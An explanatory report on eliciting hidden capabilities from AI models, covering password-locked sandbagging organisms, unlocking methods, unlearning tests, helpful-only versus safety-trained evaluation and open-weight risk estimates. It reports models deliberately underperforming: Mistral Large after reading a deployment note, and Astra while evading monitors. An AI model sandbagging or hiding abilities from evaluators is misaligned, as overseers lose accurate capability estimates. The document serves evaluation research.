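Method A adds 55 points to the locked model's score but only 7 to the control's. Those 7 points might come from a little teaching, from better formatting or from luck. If an evaluator used only locked models, methods A and B would look equally good.

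The control should resemble the locked model in everything except the ability. A much smaller model might stay at 12 only because it learns slowly. Suitable controls are easy to make for invented facts, which no model has seen, but much harder to make for programming, which depends on many other things a model learns.

### Fine-tuning on locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and explaining mistakes in code. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One solution is too little to teach a model programming, so the ability must have been there already. Recovering performance on the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one type of problem often unlocked others too, even when each type had its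 own password.

Fine-tuning worked less well in some cases:

- When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a mediocre model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but worse than they did with the password. This could be a problem for evaluators of very capable models, who may have no expert demonstrations.
- On explaining mistakes in code, training on reference answers never reached the score with the password. Training on answers from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate came very close.
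- Reinforcement learning without any demonstrations recovered most of the programming ability. It did worse on mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B solved too few problems to learn from.

Using a weak model may make up for the shortage of good demonstrations. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned locked models on annotated work by a weak model, then used reinforcement learning with the weak model as the grader. This recovered almost all of the hidden performance.

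Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers, which shouldn't teach them to do better than the weak model. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that almost any further training can partly unlock a model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by the UK AI Security Institute that tested the second requirement more directly. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to find out which were *sandbagging*, or hiding their true abilities in tests. Two were password-locked and the other three were harmless. The second team classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two once it could train the models.

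Training on a single correct solution brought out the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models, although the investigators ran out of time to try it on one of them, Oak, during the contest. But it also raised a harmless model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 10 percentage points, and an ordinary Llama model's score on part of a reasoning test by the same amount. A 10-point gain is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging.

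Oak's gain was also misleading. Its score on hacking challenges rose by about 35 points, but its password raised the score by only 13 points. The other 22 may have come from an ability that the password didn't release, or from the example itself. The method also picked the point in training when the score was highest, which favours lucky results. An evaluator who attributed all 35 points to Oak's hidden ability would have overestimated that ability nearly threefold.

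### Harder locks and random noise

To make password-locked models harder to unlock, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) added *circuit breaking*, further training that pushes a model's internal activity away from its usual pattern whenever the password is missing. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and *activation steering*, which changes a network's intermediate results while it runs. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that Hofstätter and colleagues could reveal hidden abilities with prompting and fine-tuning but not with steering. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked.

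Fine-tuning needs examples of good answers, which evaluators may not have. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) instead added small random numbers to the weights. The noise normally makes a model perform worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the hiding before it damages the ability.

One study added noise to eight models and tested them on science, mathematics, general knowledge and hazardous knowledge. For each model, it tried about 100 noise strengths with five random draws and divided the best score by the score without noise. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models with no hidden abilities, and ranged from 1.18 to more than 10 for models instructed to underperform. Two password-locked models had ratios of 5.0 and 3.1 without their passwords, and about 1.0 with them.

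The ratio can be high even when most of the ability is still hidden. If noise raises a score from 2% to 10%, the ratio is 5. But if the model scores 50% with its password, the noise has recovered only a sixth of the gap between 2% and 50%.

The most realistic case involved Mistral Large, which nobody had trained or told to underperform. While looking for the test's files, it found a note saying it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It then scored 66.6% on 30 school-level problems, and some of its reasoning included explicit plans to give wrong answers. Two of the versions with added noise scored 100%. Tice and colleagues warn that noise may work less well on harder tasks, because it can damage the ability itself as well as the behaviour that hides it.

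### Restoring a model's internal activity

Le and colleagues showed that steering can work if it sets the right value. They ran locked models on about 40 questions, with and without the password, and compared the running results that the layers add to. The average difference gave them a direction v. If h is the running result during a locked run, written as a list of numbers, they replace it with

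h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

Here h · v is the locked run's position along v, and t is the average position of runs with the password. The formula replaces the locked value with the unlocked one without changing any weights. Le and colleagues call this *reference-grafting*.

In one small Qwen model, activity along v was about −28 in locked runs and about +68 in unlocked runs. The ability returned only after this value moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31. Setting it to 0 recovered only about a third of the gap on average. This could explain why earlier attempts failed. They pushed the activity in the right direction but didn't make sure it went far enough.

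On school-level science questions, grafting recovered 94–101% of the gap in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning recovered 90–103%, and adding noise recovered at most 3%. Grafting also recovered 92–105% in three models that specialise in programming, but only 39% in a general one. In three of Hofstätter and colleagues' locked models, it recovered 94%, 99% and 44%.

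These figures overstate how well grafting finds unknown abilities, because researchers used the password to find the value of t. Without using the password, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28%. An evaluator can use password runs on harmless science questions to unlock hazardous knowledge. However, a direction taken from a model that was only instructed to underperform recovered almost nothing in a model with a trained lock.

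Grafting failed completely on a circuit-broken model from Le and colleagues, and fine-tuning recovered less than 20%, although the model still did well when given its password. On a circuit-broken model from Hofstätter and colleagues, grafting seemed to recover 89% when only the answer letter was scored. But much of the model's text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when the answers also had to make sense.

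In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), Tan, Le and Williams-King explain that the layer matters because the edit has to come after the lock has finished acting but before the model's answer is determined. Editing a single layer worked in 28 of the 33 runs without circuit breaking, with a median recovery of 96%. No single edit was enough against circuit breaking, which acts again in layer after layer. Storing the results of processing the password and inserting them into every layer did restore the full ability, but this is close to giving the model its password.

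Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) take another approach in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looking at individual *attention heads*, the units that make up an attention layer. They compared four models under instructions to answer well and to answer badly, and found the heads whose activity became least connected to that of related heads. Switching off these heads recovered more of the hidden ability than switching off random ones. A small trained correction to the same heads raised a 24-billion-weight Mistral model's MMLU score from 24% to 71%, compared with 68% for full fine-tuning.

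The results were different on Hofstätter and colleagues' Mistral models, whose locks were trained into the weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two versions of each lock, one starting from a base model and the other from a model trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
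| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Noise | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Correction to selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, five worked examples in the prompt did about as well as the new method, or better, while full fine-tuning did poorly. This seems to contradict Le and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the hidden ability. The number of examples may explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues focused on small sets, such as four or sixteen, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The locks also differed. Since no method worked best on every lock, an evaluator who wants to show that R lacks an ability should try several.

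### Testing whether a model has forgotten something

Developers sometimes use *unlearning*, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. If an unlearned model answers correctly again after fine-tuning, the knowledge may have been hidden all along, or the fine-tuning may have retaught it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell these apart:

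1. Choose a set of facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on 80% of the facts.
4. Test it on the other 20%.

Learning that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 doesn't help anyone work out when an unrelated treaty was signed. If the model can date the treaty again after retraining on other facts, the date must still have been in its weights, and retraining only made the model more likely to use it.

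They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using historical dates, general knowledge and hazardous knowledge. On facts left out of the retraining, the unlearned models' accuracy was at least 88% of the original model's after the same retraining. This ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 60%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of 53%, which is about 80% of the way from the guessing score to the original model's score.

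Deeb and Roger also used invented birthdays, which are close to a perfect control. After a model that had never seen the birthdays was retrained on some of them, it scored at most 31.2% on the others. To make a model they knew had the birthdays hidden in it, they taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Its accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays brought its accuracy on the others back to 83%. So the test recovered hidden facts without creating them in a model that had never learned them.

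Newer unlearning methods do better on this test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used it on cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%. An older method lowered the score to 28.7%, but retraining brought it back to 54.6%. Their best method lowered it to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%. That method may have removed the knowledge, or it may just hide it better, because Xiao and colleagues designed it to make changes that retraining is slow to reverse.

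Low recovery can also mean that unlearning has ruined the whole model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models recovered little because their general behaviour had collapsed. Xiao and colleagues' best model doesn't have this problem, since it scored 64.7% on general knowledge, compared with 65.1% for the original.

The retraining test works for separate facts but not for most skills. R's repairs can't be separated like facts, because learning to fix one bug often helps with others. An evaluator could use the test to check whether R still retains information about particular security flaws, but not whether it can find new ones.

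### Are artificial locks like natural ones?

The main objection to all these experiments is that real models may hide abilities differently from models locked on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password-locked model can follow one simple rule, while a natural failure might depend on context in complicated ways. Their training also made the good answers especially prominent in the model, so a few examples were enough to bring them out. Artificial locks may also be fragile. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes work in which fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data erased most behaviours that researchers had trained into such models.

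Deeb and Roger found a similar difference for knowledge. After two of the three unlearning methods they tested, retraining recovered far less of the knowledge they had added by fine-tuning than of the knowledge the model had learned in its original training. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make knowledge added this way easier to erase. Tests that use such added facts could therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

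Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to other locks. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from random weights to be locked from the start, on a toy task of applying simple functions to numbers. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still only a small number. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to fail whenever the prompt suggested a test, and grafting recovered 95–101%. But when one of these models had to write out its answers freely, grafting failed in three of four runs.

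If a method misses an ability behind an artificial lock, it can't show that R lacks one. Success on artificial locks is weaker evidence about whether the method works, because a natural lock could be harder to open. Opening one might take 1,000 examples, as many as R received, instead of one, and 1,000 examples can teach a model a lot. The evaluator would then depend much more on the control, which is hardest to build for skills like software repair.

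## Do tests of one version hold for a safety-trained version?

*Safety training* teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If a safety-trained model refuses a dangerous task in an evaluation, it scores low whether or not it could have done the task. Developers therefore often run such tests on a *helpful-only version*, which they train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, and then release a different version.

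Suppose an evaluator uses 100 security flaws to test whether R can show that such flaws are exploitable. A helpful-only version of R attempts all 100 and succeeds on 40. The safety-trained version attempts only 5 and succeeds on 2, so it scores 2%.

R still succeeds on 40% of the flaws it attempts, so its skill looks unchanged, but that is only two successes in five attempts, too few to confirm it. If safety training had halved R's skill, R would typically succeed once in five attempts, but a model with unchanged skill would also succeed at most once about a third of the time. The helpful-only version makes 100 attempts instead of five, but the developer doesn't release its weights.

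The tested version can also differ from the released one because of timing. Outside testers need access before the release, when the developer may still be training the model, so they often receive an early *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training.

### Which version produced which result

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) combines results from several versions. Four tests assess whether the model could help a novice with laboratory work that might lead to a biological weapon. OpenAI ran these on a version that refuses some questions. It reported each score both as measured and with every refusal counted as a success. The difference between the two is the share of refusals, so readers can calculate a third score that excludes them. All figures are percentages, and the threshold is OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

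| Test | As measured | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 31 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 80 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

How refusals are scored changes the conclusion only for the test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. That test has 60 questions, and the scores correspond to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals. Astra would have reached the threshold with 10 more right answers. Given its record on the questions it answered, it probably could have got that many of the 16 right, unless it refused mainly the hardest ones. Counting all 16 as right gives an upper limit for this set of questions, which suits a cautious developer.

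OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse many requests for more advanced biological design, so it also tested a helpful-only version in that area. The tests replace dangerous work with relatively harmless stand-ins, such as predicting how a change to a well-studied human protein affects its function.

| Test | Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function of altered proteins | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
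| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Protein binding | 0% | 0% | 30% |

Neither version reached any threshold, so OpenAI's conclusion doesn't depend on which one it used. But the helpful-only version was worse at predicting protein function, so its score isn't necessarily the highest the model could achieve. For that test, OpenAI sensibly put the better of the two results in its table.

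SecureBio, a nonprofit organisation that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release checkpoint of Astra, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. On one virology test, the pre-release checkpoint correctly answered 57.8% of the questions it did not refuse. The helpful-only checkpoint reached 83% of the published performance when asked to reproduce biological AI models from research papers. Combining these results into one profile of "Astra" would mix two sets of weights. Comparisons with older models have a similar problem, since OpenAI warns that its figures for them may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

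The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in runs without production safeguards. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Unlike safety training, switching off safeguards such as classifiers doesn't change the weights, so any refusals that come from training remain.

Anthropic relies on test results carrying over between versions for its paired releases. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities.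 That result also applies to the model underlying Fable 5.2, but when Fable's safeguards block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it if it concerns cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers it if it concerns biology.

For the earlier pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic argued that Fable's alignment would be similar to Mythos's because the underlying model was the same. That argument is sound for anything that depends only on the network, but it can't show how well the classifiers work or what the replacement model does.

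### Early checkpoints can be weaker or stronger

A checkpoint from earlier in training has different weights from the release, so evaluators need some other reason to apply its results to the release. Early checkpoints can be weaker or stronger than the release, and recent Claude models include an example of each, so evaluators can't assume either. A dangerous ability found in a weaker checkpoint would also be in the release, while a stronger checkpoint's failure to show that ability would be reassuring.

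Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes an early internal version of Claude Mythos Preview from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to a small group of cyber defenders in April 2026. Epoch AI suggests that this difference helps explain why some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the UK AI Security Institute also first reviewed an early version, and later found a substantial gap between its abilities and those of the final version.

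In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research and development than the released model. METR tested it under the name "Model 3 Early", but the conclusions thezvi quotes have "Claude Mythos 5.2" in brackets instead. One conclusion is that the model probably can't fully automate AI research at Anthropic. If so, the weaker released model probably can't either. METR's finding that the model is "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers is harder to apply to the released version, which may have lost some of that lead.

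thezvi thinks Anthropic may have weakened the release on purpose, to stay below one of its own risk thresholds. That is speculation, and further training can shift a model's abilities without anyone intending it. The simplest check would be to run a small set of the same tasks on both versions. If their scores match, the longer and more expensive tests are more likely to hold for the release as well.

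### Does safety training change only what a model tries?

Harding and Sharadin give the main argument for applying helpful-only results to a safety-trained model, based on their distinction between trying and succeeding. They discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's replies, a second model learns their preferences, and training rewards replies that the second model rates highly. They argue that for most harmful tasks this makes the model try less often but leaves its success rate when it does try unchanged. They have several reasons:

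- The training makes very few updates compared with the original training.
- Common methods penalise large shifts away from the original model's outputs.
- Further training easily reverses the effect, even when nobody intends it to.
- Some prompts get the model to do what it would normally refuse.

The last two are the stronger evidence. If a refusing model does the task well after a change of prompt, it must have kept most of what the task requires. The small size of the change is weaker evidence, because a small change can have a large effect. Changing a few dozen weights can sometimes bring out much of an ability, so training might remove one with an equally small change.

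Measurements on harmless tasks mostly support the argument. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after this kind of training on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, and the average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. However, gains on some exams could have offset losses on others, and the training covered helpfulness as well as safety. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues found losses on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. They greatly reduced these losses by mixing in some of the original kind of training.

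Astra's scores on the biological design tests fit this pattern of small differences in both directions. Those tasks are fairly harmless, so the safety-trained model probably attempted most of them, and it did about as well as the helpful-only version. This is good evidence that safety training preserved general biological skill, but weaker evidence about skills needed only for harmful work, which the tests deliberately avoid.

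A model may refuse a task that it couldn't do anyway. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign by itself, the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version attempted the task but performed well below the level needed. Without the second test, one might have assumed that Opus 5 could run such a campaign if it didn't refuse.

The argument also depends on recognising when a model performs below its ability. OpenAI used automatic detectors to find refusals in Astra's biology answers, but a model can underperform without refusing, as Astra did in OpenAI's study of safety research. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could also deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. Correcting scores only for refusals would miss both kinds of underperformance.

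The biology results for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, may include such a case. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi describes slightly lower scores than before on OpenAI's novice-level tests, large improvements in a test by Sequitur Research, and both gains and losses in SecureBio's. He favours the explanation that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. But the evaluators used different tasks, which could produce the same disagreement. Comparing each result with that of a helpful-only version would help distinguish between these explanations, provided that version didn't hold back as well.

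Finally, the argument depends on safety measures coming late and changing little, which is less true than it used to be. OpenAI says Astra's alignment work extends from the choice of its original training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. A helpful-only version with the same original training would share any effect of that data, so comparing it with the released version can't show what the data removed.

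### A model that never tries

The hardest case for this argument is perfect safety training, after which no prompt gets the model to attempt a harmful task. The conditional account seems to imply that even this model keeps the ability to do the task. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that "it would succeed if it tried" is either true or false of this model, because they use "trying" in a thin sense. But they accept the problem for the sake of argument.

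The repair they borrow from Mandelkern and colleagues requires that some practically available action would lead to success if the model tried it. That action can be something other than the harmful task itself. For example, a nervous dancer who flails whenever she tries to dance might still dance well by trying to follow her partner.

Suppose perfect training has made R's probability of attempting to write an attack negligible for every input, so that this action is never practically available. R still helps programmers write tests that show whether a flaw is present, attempting these 95% of the time. If such a test nearly always works as an attack, the repaired account implies that R can write attacks, although it never tries to. The account implies that R can't write them if the tests never work as attacks and no other route is available.

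So perfect training would have to close every such route, including useful ones. OpenAI's recent releases show the drawback. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened the default restrictions, and acknowledges that the new model is less useful than the old one for permitted cybersecurity work.

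The repaired account is sensible for people who can only send prompts to R, but less helpful for people who have R's weights. Suppose two models both decline or fail every harmful task, whatever the prompt. One has the knowledge to do the tasks but has had perfect safety training, and the other never learned the relevant knowledge. On the repaired account, both lack the ability. But 20 training examples might be enough for the first to succeed, while the second might still fail after 100,000. A developer needs to know which of the two it has before publishing the weights, and no test that leaves the weights unchanged can establish this for certain.

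### What someone could make from published weights

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Refusals could offer little protection, because anyone who downloaded the models could train them further. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to build the most dangerous version they could, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

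They used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss in two areas. In biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. In cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in an environment where it could write and run code. They then compared it with other models on OpenAI's tests for severe risks. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open models, it may have slightly increased what was possible in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. METR published a summary of its own input to the risk assessment, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

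This study doesn't show whether gpt-oss could already do the tasks before the training, which could have revealed old abilities, taught new ones or done both. The distinction hardly matters for the decision about release, because an attacker with the same resources could also do both, so the fine-tuned model was the right one to test. The comparison with other open models also made sense, because publishing weights adds less danger if equally capable models are already available.

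The result depends on how good OpenAI's attempt was, because "worst-case" means the worst that its researchers produced with their data, methods and budget. Someone might later find better training data or build a better scaffold and use it with the published weights, which would still be available. OpenAI similarly describes its test results for Astra as a lower bound that more fine-tuning or different scaffolds could exceed.

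*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, provides evidence that developers can make some abilities hard to restore. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained some on unfiltered data and others on data with text about dangerous biology removed, so that those models never learned it. The researchers controlled each model's training data, which is an advantage over comparing finished commercial models.

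The filtered models resisted further training of up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models protected by existing methods applied after the original training. The filtering caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. So a safety measure can affect what a model is able to do, not only what it tries to do. The retraining test for unlearning checks whether this is also true when a developer tries to remove knowledge after training.

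However, the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might, because they still had the general skill of working with a text. An evaluator who only fine-tuned such a model could therefore underestimate what people would achieve by giving it documents. The study also tested only models that are small by current standards. A larger one might work out more of the missing knowledge from the biology it had been allowed to learn.

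The two studies are compatible because OpenAI measured how dangerous further training could make one particular model, while *Deep Ignorance* measured how much filtering a model's data slows such training down. Together they suggest that a helpful-only result is a reasonable guide to a model whose only protection is late safety training, but a poor guide to a model with filtered data if the helpful-only version was trained on unfiltered data.

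### The service, its users and the weights

Many disputes about which version to test come from treating three questions as one:

| Question | What to test |
|---|---|
| What will the released service do? | The service as sold, with its filters, system prompt and any replacement models |
| What can users get from it? | The same service, with people who are persistent, skilled or deliberately misusing it |
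| What could someone holding the weights make of them? | The best versions that a serious effort at fine-tuning, scaffolding and adding documents can produce |

When independent evaluators tested Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, a flagged request produced a refusal. They could count it as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer instead. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, each evaluator chose between a "pure" evaluation, which tried to measure Fable without Opus 4.8's influence, and a "practical" one, which included refusals and replacements. The pure score is more informative about the network, while customers need the practical one. However, leaving out flagged tasks to get a pure score can also leave out the tasks where the network's ability matters most.

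A service's answers may also vary with the user. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests when a user has been flagged as a possible high risk, so the same weights can respond differently to two people who type the same request. Anthropic lets approved organisations use Mythos 5.2, whose safeguards are looser than Fable's. Test results from one kind of account may not hold for another.

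Persistent users can get help that a service usually refuses. If a service gives harmful help in response to only 1 in 500 disguised requests, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 45% chance of getting it at least once. The average refusal rate would make the service look much safer than that. So in one of its tests, OpenAI counts Astra as having withstood an attacker only if it withstood every attempt within the attacker's budget.

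It also depends on what users contribute. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it, and note that inexperienced programmers might write malware with a model that couldn't write it alone. Anthropic studied this kind of help by giving teams difficult biological tasks and access to Mythos 5.2. Thezvi reports that graders estimated it would have taken 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But the teams also had trouble with the product and its tools, so the result measures what they could do with that setup. A team with better software might have got more from the same weights.

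With a closed release, the developer keeps control of the weights and can adjust a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. Tests of the service and its users are therefore the most relevant, as long as evaluators repeat them when the safeguards change. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early use, so evaluators can't assume that measurements of what the older service refused apply to the newer one.

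Developers that keep their weights private still need to know what modified versions of their models could do. Thieves might steal the weights, and the developer's own staff may use versions without the public safeguards. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and monitors the model's internal use for these reasons. A helpful-only result remains relevant, but how much it should count depends on how likely such access is.

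The service hardly matters in an open release, because users can run the weights without it. Suppose R's developer has offered R behind filters for a year and nobody has managed to misuse it. That is good evidence for continuing the service, but it gives the official little basis for deciding whether to allow publication of the weights. For that decision, the developer would have to test fine-tuned versions of R that it never intends to sell.

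## How do developers and regulators treat a changed model?

Before publishing R's weights, the developer can test only the fine-tuned versions that other people could make with today's methods, but the weights will still be available when someone invents new ones. Developers deal with this by leaving a safety margin and testing again after a change. Lawmakers have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one and who is then responsible for it.

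### Leaving room for additions nobody has tried

A *safety margin* is the distance between the score a developer considers dangerous and the lower score at which it takes precautions. Suppose R would be dangerous if it could exploit 60 of 100 security flaws, and the developer expects later additions to raise its score by at most 15 points. The developer should then take precautions once R scores 45.

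*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) suggests a safety margin because later additions to a model may increase the dangerous capabilities evaluators measure today. A developer can build the margin into a test by making it easier to pass. In 2023, for example, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and considered a threshold reached once the model passed half the tasks.

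It is harder to decide how big the margin should be. Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. These studies used different tests, and five points on one test can be a bigger improvement than five on another. They therefore converted each improvement into a *compute-equivalent gain*. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, and the gain is how many times more of it a developer would need to get the same improvement without the addition:

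1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Make the addition and measure the improved performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to perform that well without the addition.
4. The gain is C′ / C.

One of their examples is a system that writes many solutions to a mathematics problem and uses a second model, a verifier, to choose one. Researchers trained the verifier to judge every step of a solution instead of only the final answer, and the share of problems solved rose by about 8 percentage points. Without this change, a model with about 200 times as much training compute scored 20 points higher. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, then

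gain = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The data often give only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned through fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts and mathematics. The gain was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's original training. Most of the additions in the review had gains above 5, and some above 20. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

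The measure depends on how much models improve with compute alone. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 20 repairs in R's family of models. The fine-tuning that took R from 12 repairs to 61 then has a gain of 10^(49/20), or about 280. If ten times as much compute adds 40 repairs, the gain is only about 17. Davidson and colleagues found similar differences in real data. They estimated that fine-tuning one model on scientific papers had a gain of about 1,700 on one mathematics test and 5 on another, and they consider some of their highest estimates implausible. They also consider the measure meaningless for tasks such as browsing the web, which no model can do without a scaffold, however much compute went into its training.

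Anthropic's public log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) shows how hard it is to set a margin in practice. The policy's first version included a sixfold "scaling buffer". In October 2024 the company acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, because its methods couldn't give confident predictions. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, a single good addition could use up a sixfold margin, at least on the tasks it helps with. They expect returns to diminish as additions are combined, but had too little data to say how quickly.

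### Which failures evaluators should fix

Another approach is to look at why a model failed. METR (2024) published example guidelines for estimating what a model could do with moderate further work, without requiring evaluators to do all of that work. Evaluators first improve the model's setup on a set of development tasks. They give it basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold available. They then run it on separate test tasks and sort the failures by cause:

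| Kind of failure | Example | What to do on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and run the task again, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and leave any failures that remain |

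In the tool loop, R failed to repair 42 of the 100 bugs. Suppose that 10 of these failures are spurious, 8 are tradeoffs and 24 are real. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises R's score from 58 to 68, and counting the tradeoffs too raises it to 76. Both figures may be too high, because R might still fail some of those tasks after the fix. For a safety decision, overestimating R is usually better than underestimating it.

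Under the guidelines, a failure caused by missing knowledge is spurious if adding the same text to every prompt, such as the current date or an explanation of the tools, would fix it. The failure is real if the model lacks a fact that matters only for a particular task. An evaluator following this rule wouldn't credit R with repairs that require notes about a particular project. That makes sense for measuring R's general skill, but it would underestimate what people could do with R if the notes were public.

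At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. METR recommends checking these claims later, by having another team try to beat the score or by comparing the projection with what later agents achieve. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses, and it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as expected.

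METR (2024) compared how much an agent improved from OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 and from METR's own additions. It ran agents on 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, system administration and question answering. A simple agent succeeded on 5% of them with the base version of GPT-4 and on 30% with the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

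So a model that its developer has already trained well as an agent may need a much smaller margin than a base model. METR's experiment doesn't show how much smaller, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which allowed only one kind of training. The experiment also didn't focus on dangerous tasks, for which OpenAI may have done less training and left more room for improvement.

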